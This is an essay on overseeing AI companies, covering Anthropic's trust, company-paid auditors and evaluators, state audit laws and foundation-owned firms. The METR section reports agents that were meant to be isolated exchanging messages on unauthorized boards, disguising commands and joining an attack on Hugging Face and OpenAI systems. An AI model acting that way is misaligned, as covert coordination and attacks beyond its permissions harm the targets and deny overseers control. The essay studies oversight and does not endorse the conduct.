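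How much an unused override restrains the trustees depends on what they would lose. Let D be the value to the mission of winning a dispute, for example by getting a dangerous model delayed. Let V be the value of everything the Trust could do afterwards if it kept its power, and p the chance that the founders and employees would respond with an override. The trustees gain D if nobody overrules them and lose V if somebody does, so they should go ahead only if

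p < D / (D + V)

If the delay is worth 30 and the Trust's future influence is worth 100, the trustees should back down when the chance of failure exceeds 23 percent. They should therefore back down even if they think they have a three-in-four chance of getting their way. Brave and honest trustees could make this choice, and an outsider would see only a Trust that agreed with management.

Trustees who share Mowshowitz's expectation that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left will put a higher value on keeping their power until then. If V is 200 instead of 100, they should risk a dispute only if the chance of an override is below 13 percent. The rule that will eventually end the founders' control thus gives these trustees a reason to avoid annoying the founders now. Trustees who expect the most dangerous decisions within the next few years would value that future power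 less, because it might arrive too late to be of use. With V at 30, they should risk a dispute unless an override is more likely than not.

Another reader of Stein-Perlman's essay thought that few boards work well and that outsiders should expect this one to be mediocre without a lot of evidence to the contrary. Someone else asked whether such bodies fail because of their design or because of how people run them. The two are hard to separate in the Trust's case, because an override that employees would never support can do harm only if the trustees believe employees would support it. The trustees could give one of their four board seats to someone with a record of disagreeing with the founders and see how the founders react. They would then know more before they have to make a decision about a dangerous model.

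## Auditors and evaluators admitted and paid by the company they check

Trustees and directors who want evidence from someone other than management can turn to outside auditors and evaluators. But the company usually chooses them, pays them and decides what they may see, so their evidence can also depend on management.

Suppose a company can choose among three auditors who differ only in strictness. Given the same facts, the first has a 10 percent chance of reporting a serious fault, the second 30 percent and the third 50 percent. If the auditor is picked at random, the chance of an unfavourable report is 30 percent. If the company knows the auditors' reputations and picks the most lenient, the chance is 10 percent. Letting the company choose can therefore cut unfavourable reports by two-thirds, even if no auditor lies or takes a favour.

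An auditor who has been lenient enough to get the job also wants to keep it. Let Y be the auditor's yearly profit from the client, r the chance each year that the client renews the contract if the reports are favourable, and u the chance if they are unfavourable. An auditor whose renewal chance is r can expect r / (1 − r) further years of work, so unfavourable reporting costs

Y × (r / (1 − r) − u / (1 − u))

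If Y is $200,000, r is 0.9 and u is 0.5, the auditor can expect nine more years of work after pleasing the client and one more after displeasing it. An honest report that displeases the client therefore costs the auditor $1.6 million in expected fees, which Tirole's model would subtract from the supervisor's reward for reporting. If someone other than the client assigns auditors without regard to their findings, r equals u and honesty costs the auditor nothing, however large the fee.

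For a research group that takes no fee, Y is the value of another year's access to the company's models.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the reports went to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative on 473 plants.

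The researchers divided the plants at random into two groups of about the same size. One group went on hiring auditors as before. In the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor threaten to stop paying. Independent technicians also repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

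The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

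The fall in pollution matters most, because it means that honest reports changed what the plants did. Plant managers presumably expected the regulator to act on a bad reading. An honest report would do less good if it went only to those managers.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Random assignment removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, while back-checks help stop lazy auditors from inventing numbers. The method also suits pollution better than AI. A second team can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument a few days later, but the result of a safety test on a model depends on how hard each team tries. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, which AI doesn't yet have.

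### What outside testers get

As of September 2025, no rulebook required AI developers to share their models for evaluation, according to Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025). Developers had made public commitments instead, and Hersey thought OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with the organizations that test their models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further, requiring companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

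Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and tried to break its safeguards. A US government centre and a Microsoft team also tested it. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. At most, testers could use the model with its safety filters switched off and a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. These versions show what a criminal could do with the model if its safeguards failed. OpenAI also supplied early checkpoints, snapshots taken before the model was finished, which may behave differently from the released product.

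The government funds the UK institute, so no AI company can punish it by withholding a fee. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. A company that disliked the institute's last report could offer it one week of testing instead of three, or an earlier snapshot, and blame the release schedule.

In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive their developers, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in its own report on the model and wrote that further training had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but it risked fairly little, because by then it was releasing a different version. Publishing the same advice about a finished model a week before launch would have been a harder test of its openness.

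OpenAI divides its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on real tasks from their own fields. People who review its methods judge tests that OpenAI designed and ran, so they depend on what the company tells them about how hard it tried. The company has also published advice for evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hopes will inform standards across the field. Much of this advice may be good, since few organizations have run more tests of advanced models, but it gives a company that is being evaluated a say in what counts as a valid evaluation.

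In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which compares AI companies' safety practices, credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. It also found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how its agents had behaved in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the terms under which an evaluator has worked.

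METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, spending credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for people to read, so they relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI also had to switch off safeguards that were blocking the work, so METR depended on the company for its tools as well as its evidence.

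OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The question was fair because some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, but answering yes would also put some of the blame on the people who wrote the test.

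The exclusions were more convenient for OpenAI. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' attacks on more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. METR could therefore say a lot about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

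The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had recently said investigators in a case like this should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR read transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning and spoke with nine researchers. It could not run the model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers, and it was not allowed to examine training.

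OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to print thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, and METR paraphrased some of the others in the published version. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. One useful protection for METR was a statement on the first page saying whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions without an explanation in the text, and METR wrote there that OpenAI had not.

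METR reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else. An evaluator that was simply protecting its host would not have published these findings, or traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, as METR did, to estimate how much evidence was missing.

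In a footnote, METR also explains why it might have held back. It relies on good working relationships with companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

METR probably got more data because it was open about gaps in the evidence. Its first visit was supposed to last two days and cover about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR complained about incomplete data in its early reports, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much broader set. OpenAI may simply have wanted a better investigation, but a company that hopes to cite an independent report also has a reason to supply enough data that the evaluator won't call the evidence inadequate.

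One reader of the report's LessWrong version blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms for access" while taking credit for having an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American plane crashes, imposed by law if necessary. The Board doesn't need an airline's invitation, so it can criticize one airline without risking its access to others. METR's terms were much better than no investigation, but they left OpenAI to decide whether to allow one.

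### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

METR's investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack, whereas an embedded evaluator might have learned about the message boards in May. Embedded evaluators could also examine models that a company uses or tests internally, which an examination before public release can easily miss.

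An evaluator who works alongside a company's engineers for a year will find it harder to write a report that delays their product, and may start to see the company as a future employer. American bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks but rotate them, partly for this reason. Those examiners also have legal authority, and a bank can't remove one for being difficult.

A promise to admit evaluators leaves open who selects and pays them, whether the company can end their stay, and whether they can publish or warn a regulator without its permission. If the company decides all of this, the evaluators will know more than METR did but have as much reason to be careful not to displease the company, and perhaps more, since they would risk their daily work and not just the next invitation. Because OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic, its terms may be no stricter than Anthropic's.

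### The audit laws of 2026

AI companies have mostly arranged their own outside checks, but American states began to regulate these checks in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue exceeds $500 million. California passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a process for officially recognizing independent verifiers (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework.

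| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who may pay? | The company | The company, if the pay is reasonable | The company, at market rates |
| Can pay depend on the findings? | No | Only a general ban on interests that impair independence | No |
| Moves between auditor and company | No specific ban, but the report must list conflicts of interest | No job talks during the audit, and a 12-month wait before auditing work one was responsible for as an employee | The state agency must consider conflicts of interest |
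| Main date | Audits from January 2028 | Compulsory registration from January 2029 | Criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |

All three laws let the company pay the people who check it. Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the result, which prevents the most direct pressure. But that ban would not remove the pressure in the example at the start of this section, where the auditor's $1.6 million came from future contracts that could each pay a fixed fee. None of the laws assigns auditors to companies, requires a company to change auditors after some years, or stops it from dropping one whose report it disliked. Accountants who audit listed American companies face stricter rules. The lead partner on an audit must rotate after five years, and a public board inspects the firms' work, somewhat as back-checks did in Gujarat.

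AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on the people who do the audits. Auditors can't examine systems they helped to build, and individuals can't look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law dropped this, so an auditor can discuss a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

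The same law requires auditors to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This could be its most useful rule, because auditors who would rather not offend a client will now have to disclose such gaps, as METR chose to do. But under AB 1405 the report goes to the company and doesn't have to be published.

Illinois is better on access and publication. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state. It must explain its redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

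The state may never see the unredacted report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to it. The company only has to keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, but the law doesn't say how. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the readings themselves.

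The Illinois auditor also checks whether a company has followed the state's rules and its own published safety framework. The company writes that framework, including the thresholds for when a model is too risky. A company that makes modest promises could therefore pass easily and avoid the embarrassing report that ambitious promises would risk. The audit would still catch a developer that skipped its own safety review.

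SB 813 gives companies a different reason to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system had an audit meeting recognized standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This makes an audit worth buying, but a lenient audit is nearly as valuable as a strict one unless the court looks closely at who carried it out. The agency can reduce the danger of lenient audits by suspending verifiers with conflicts of interest, and verifiers must report changes in their funding every year.

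In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, founded the auditing institute AVERI, which supported the Illinois law. MINT Research reports that AVERI's framework defines four levels of assurance and treats deep, secure access to non-public information as essential to a credible audit. Even if auditors had such access, the company being audited would still decide whether to renew their contract.

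At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so no court could make a signatory keep an auditor it had come to dislike. It also could not easily replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead only if that rule requires independent audits.

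## What foundation-owned firms show about independent owners

An AI company can let an auditor's contract lapse, but it can't remove its owner. In northern Europe, nonprofit foundations control many ordinary businesses, and nobody outside such a foundation can vote out its directors or buy the company against their wishes. Some foundations have held this power for generations, including the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the Danish brewer since 1882.

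Economists call a foundation that controls a company an industrial foundation. A founder typically gives it a controlling stake in his company late in life, writes a charter setting out its purpose, and picks the first directors, who then usually elect their own successors. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable, so the founder binds himself in Elster's strict sense, although he mostly binds his children, who might otherwise have inherited the shares.

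Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these foundations for thirty years. In *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a review for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary, Thomsen (2026) reports that foundation-owned companies make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market and do more than 30 percent of Danish business research. The best known is Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Germany, home of the foundation-owned engineering company Bosch, has more industrial foundations than Denmark, but they seem to matter less to its economy.

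### Directors who gain nothing from profit

The directors of these foundations have little financial reason to do the job well, but a chief executive also has little to threaten or tempt them with. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that Danish foundations paid their directors a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year, roughly a third of what directors of listed companies received, and that a tenth were paid nothing. Their average age was 64, so few were probably hoping for a better job later. They rarely if ever own shares in the company, and private parties generally can't sue them for running it badly.

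Studies mostly find that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others, although economists would expect foundations to be careless supervisors for the same reasons. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that, among the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, those owned by foundations did slightly better. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared foundation-owned listed companies with others of similar size in the same industry, using data from more than 40 countries between 2001 and 2020. The matched sample had 296 companies, 97 of them under a foundation's control. The foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable as the others, and investors valued them at least as highly.

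Foundation-owned companies also seem to last longer. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30 percent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 percent for the others. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, and they lost fewer managers after adjusting for the size of their management teams. The differences were smaller in a comparison with family businesses alone, which were not significantly more likely to close or merge than foundation-owned companies.

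Part of the gap in survival arises because a company has to last long enough for its founder to give it to a foundation, which typically happens perhaps 30 years after the company starts. Even among companies that had reached the age of 30, 80 percent of the ordinary ones had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. But founders may choose foundation ownership for companies that are unusually solid. Comparisons of profit have a similar weakness. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary Danish companies, which then drop out of the stock-market data, while foundations generally refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in.

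Industrial foundations also help fund much of this research. Thomsen is the Novo Nordisk Foundation's professor in the subject, according to Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), a correction to the 2018 study of survival, disclosed that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Thomsen's review includes some unflattering ones, such as slower sales growth. But a researcher who hopes for another grant is in much the same position as an evaluator who hopes for another invitation, and the findings would carry more weight if researchers without such funding had replicated them.

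A bigger problem with applying these studies to AI is that they measure profit and survival, and for most industrial foundations the company's success is the mission. Hansmann and Thomsen consider the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, typical. It puts the continuation of the business first and leaves what remains for good causes. The foundation's directors and the company's managers therefore want nearly the same thing. The studies are good evidence that owners with no profit motive can look after a business, but weak evidence that they would sacrifice profit for a purpose the managers don't share.

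### Managerial distance

Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen also asked which foundations do the job best. In 39 percent of their cases, the foundation's board and the company's overlapped completely, while a few foundations shared no directors with the company. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), an earlier version of the study, they called this separation managerial distance.

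The 2018 version covers 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and gives each foundation a point for every yes to these questions:

1. Do no more than two of its directors sit on the company's board?
2. Do private investors own some of the company's shares?
3. Do some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange?
4. Does the foundation control more than one company?
5. Does it have a different address from the company?
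6. Does its charter give it a general charitable purpose?

No company got a yes on both the second and third questions, so the highest possible score is five. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher. The average return was 5 percent. On assets of $1 billion, a company whose foundation scored four would earn about $33 million more a year than one whose foundation scored one. On the first question alone, companies with little overlap earned 6.4 percent on their assets, while the others earned 3.8 percent. Hansmann and Thomsen think these gaps are too large to come from governance alone.

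The figures on chief executive turnover are more informative about supervision than the figures on profit. The companies changed their chief executive in about 6.5 percent of years, which is low by international standards. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds of a change by 1.6, enough to raise an average company's yearly chance to about 10 percent. The link seemed stronger when profits were poor, as expected if distant boards are quicker to replace weak managers. But the data don't separate dismissals from retirements.

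Companies did better than average when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board, and worse when more of them or none did. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep a foundation informed without making it supervise itself. By this standard, the OpenAI Foundation, with nine of its eleven directors on both boards, is much too close to its company, and Anthropic's Trust, with no trustee on the company's board, may be slightly too separate. But only about eight of the 110 foundations had no overlap, so the evidence against complete separation is weak.

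Having a full-time chief executive didn't seem to help a foundation either. About a third of the foundations employed one, and their companies were less profitable than the others. Perhaps a person who spends every working day on one company comes to see it as its managers do. An enforcer that hires its own staff would have to guard against the same problem, although engineers who rerun safety tests have a narrower task than a foundation's chief executive.

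A profitable company can more easily afford outside directors and a separate office, so profit might lead to distance rather than result from it. To check this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the foundations. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, whereas companies that were more profitable in 1998 did not go on to have higher scores. This makes reverse causation less likely, but a single year's profit is a noisy measure. Few foundations changed their arrangements during the study, so the study can't show what happens when a foundation becomes more distant from its company.

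Danish savings banks come closer to a test of board overlap. A 1988 law let them become listed companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some had failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations for not monitoring them. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011. Banks under all kinds of ownership failed in many countries in 2008, so overlap can't fully explain the Danish failures, but the foundations were in a poor position to notice mistakes that most of their directors had helped to make.

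### What Danish law adds

Because nobody can vote out a foundation's directors, a Danish public authority checks that each industrial foundation obeys the law and its own charter. Foundations must send it audited accounts that disclose any dealings in which a director has a conflict of interest. The authority can make a board lower excessive fees, and it can replace directors, but only after gross violations. It can't step in merely because the company is making little money. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case in which it had replaced directors, at a foundation created to escape creditors.

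The directors of a Danish foundation can't change its charter without the authority's approval, which the law allows mainly when an old provision has become unworkable or unsuitable. Shareholders and employees can't approve a change in the authority's place. In this respect, a Danish foundation is safer than Anthropic's Trust, whose powers the founders and employees can apparently change together.

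The law also limits who may sit on the board. A foundation needs at least three directors, and the founder and his close relatives can't form a majority without the authority's consent. Employees have a right to elect some of the directors but did so at only 21 percent of the foundations in the study. After a government committee reported in 2012, Denmark adopted a rule that discourages foundations from filling most of their board with the company's directors, though a foundation may do so if it explains why. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, describes a model law for other countries that would likewise require three directors and the disclosure of dealings with related parties. Each country would choose its form of supervision.

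An authority of this kind could stop an AI company's foundation from quietly abandoning its charter or enriching its directors. It would help less with the most important decisions, because it checks only whether they are legal, and a mission as broad as OpenAI's leaves nearly everything to the directors' judgment.

### Novo Nordisk's owner replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77 percent of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as other investors' shares. By 2025 the company was losing market share in the United States to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since the middle of 2024. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company until the end of 2016, began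 attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

The company's directors then proposed to renew the board gradually, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change, and Sørensen thought the board had been slow to see what was happening in the American market. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would step down. Shareholders elected their replacements 24 days later, and Sørensen became chair of the company as well as the Foundation.

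This was a more drastic step than the one OpenAI's board took in 2023, and it was not reversed. Nobody could undo it by offering the staff the same work elsewhere, because Novo Nordisk's business depends on patents and factories that employees can't take with them. The Foundation also had a leader who knew the company from the inside, so it didn't need the executives or the directors to explain the problem. Other investors had lost money too and wanted the same recovery, whatever they thought of the Foundation's methods. The Foundation had to overcome the directors' objections, but its purpose didn't conflict with raising the share price. Its success is good evidence that such an owner will act on commercial failure, though a decision to hold back a profitable product would be a harder test.

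Novo Nordisk's Foundation will find the next failure harder to judge, because Sørensen, as head of the Foundation, would have to supervise a strategy he had overseen as head of the company. Sharing a single chair does not lower the score on Hansmann and Thomsen's scale.

### Votes without profits at Bosch

At Bosch, a charity called the Robert Bosch Stiftung owns about 94 percent of the capital and receives most of the profits, but has no votes. A separate partnership, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93 percent of the votes and almost none of the capital. The founder's family holds most of the rest. The arrangement dates from 1964.

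Bosch's charity can spend its dividends on health and education without deciding whether a factory should close. The partners of the Industrietreuhand, who make such decisions, don't lose money for themselves or their favourite causes if they accept a smaller profit. The OpenAI Foundation has both the charitable and the controlling role, whereas Anthropic's Trust is closer to the Industrietreuhand. But the charity that would gain most from higher profits at Bosch has no vote, and nobody else there has a financial stake comparable to those of Anthropic's founders, staff and investors.

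The Bosch design does not by itself keep the voters independent of management. Former heads of the company have usually led the Industrietreuhand. Franz Fehrenbach, chief executive until 2012, later led both the partnership and the supervisory board. Few outside trustees could judge a plan with as little help as people like him, but they may be judging strategies they began and successors they chose.

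### The Hershey trustees and the attorney general

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust that pays for a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees, who had about 77 percent of the votes, decided to sell. Their decision was reasonable, because much of the school's money was in a single company. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, but people in the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale, although his own office had reportedly encouraged the trustees to diversify. A judge temporarily blocked it in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, and many of them soon left the board.

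It isn't clear that Fisher protected the trust's purpose. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick studied how the share price moved when the trustees announced the sale and when they abandoned it, and concluded that the trust was a costly owner. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was a single episode, and that Hershey's shares outperformed its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Even so, a sale would have given the school's pupils a safer endowment, and the people who kept their jobs could vote for Fisher. An elected official may well protect local voters better than a charity's intended beneficiaries, and almost none of the beneficiaries of a foundation that is supposed to benefit all of humanity vote in California or Delaware.

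Later interventions were better justified. The trustees chose their own successors, the children at the school could hardly supervise them, and critics questioned their fees and their purchase of a golf course. Agreements with the attorney general's office in 2013 and 2016 restricted the trustees' pay and limited them to ten years on the board. Nobody else seems to have been both able and willing to impose these limits. The office wasn't entirely remote from the trustees, though, since LeRoy Zimmerman, a former attorney general of Pennsylvania, chaired the trust for several years before the first agreement.

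### Old companies and new ones

Foundation ownership suits some companies much better than others. Thomsen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it requires enough capital and cash flow to pay for a large part of a company's growth. In a review, Thomsen calls limited access to outside capital the model's main weakness, because foundations don't like to issue shares that would dilute their control, and cites a study of companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that found slower sales growth at foundation-owned companies. A brewer can accept slower growth, but for an AI company that believes its mission depends on building the most advanced models, it would probably mean giving up the mission as the company understands it.

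Raising money needn't cost a foundation its votes. If each of its shares carries v votes and everyone else's carry one, it keeps a majority as long as its fraction of the capital is greater than

1 / (v + 1)

A foundation whose shares carry ten votes each, against one vote for other shares, can keep a majority of votes with just over 9 percent of the capital. The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic require no capital. But investors who can't outvote a foundation can still refuse to put in more money, or set conditions. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI, with a right to cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. A foundation whose company funds itself from its own earnings seldom has to negotiate such terms.

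A stock-market listing may also affect a foundation-owned company that has outside investors, though the evidence is mixed. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and earned more than listed ones, and they suspect that outside shareholders press for quick profits. In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish sample, listed companies had higher profits, but few companies were listed, and the difference disappeared when the study controlled for other features of governance.

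AI companies also depend more on scarce staff than most foundation-owned companies do. In research that Thomsen reviews, foundation-owned companies pay more and keep their employees longer, which is reassuring for an owner who wants a stable company. But few of those employees could leave with a colleague and rebuild the business within months, as OpenAI's researchers might have done at Microsoft.

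Timing may matter as much as money or staff. A Danish foundation usually takes over after the founder's career has ended, and Hansmann and Thomsen think its directors work hard partly because they see themselves as his heirs. They give the lack of a celebrated founder as one reason the savings banks did badly. At Anthropic, the trustees are supposed to check founders who still run the company and can claim to know better than anyone what they meant by its mission. The Trust would be more like a Danish foundation after most of the founders had left, if it still had its powers.

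## The danger of enforcers no one can remove

If nobody can remove an enforcer, its bad decisions may go uncorrected. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept the common worry that mission boards will do too little, since founders, investors and staff with shares all push them towards profit. But they argue that such boards may also do too much and hurt both their investors and their own mission, which they call "double trouble".

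A company can reward directors for raising profits because it can measure profits, but it can't write a similar contract for benefiting humanity. Shareholders can also vote out an ordinary director who blunders. The paper argues that directors who elect one another have neither incentive, and calls them "agents without principals". A founder can choose the first directors carefully, but those directors choose their successors, and twenty years later the board may consist of people the founder never met.

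By the paper's count, only three companies have self-appointed directors or trustees who can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The paper leaves out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controlling owners want profit, and Bosch because it has no outside investors to override.

### What Unilever agreed to

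Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it famous for progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak. Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bought the company in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*.

To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board on which it filled two of the eleven seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove a colleague. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and, through the chief executive, the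 staff.

For about twenty years the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Vermont and Unilever kept it open.

### The licence in Israel

Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. From about 2014, campaigners pressed Ben & Jerry's board to end those sales. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan how to stop selling in Israeli settlements. Israeli law doesn't let a company refuse to sell in a place because of its location, so Zinger couldn't easily stop selling in the settlements and continue elsewhere.

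On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the business in Israel and the territories, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, so he can now sell the ice cream there indefinitely. The directors went to court on 5 July, after the transfer had closed.

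The directors later alleged that Unilever had also stopped paying them. A settlement in December 2022 led to another lawsuit in 2024, and in 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity supported by the ice-cream business. That December Unilever finished moving its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum then limited directors to nine years on the board, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors appointed by the parent company.

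Magnum argues that the directors had become ineligible rather than been removed, and the directors are challenging this. The charity joined the case after Magnum stopped funding it, although Magnum said it was committed to continuing (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In August 2026 a judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

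### What the dispute cost Unilever

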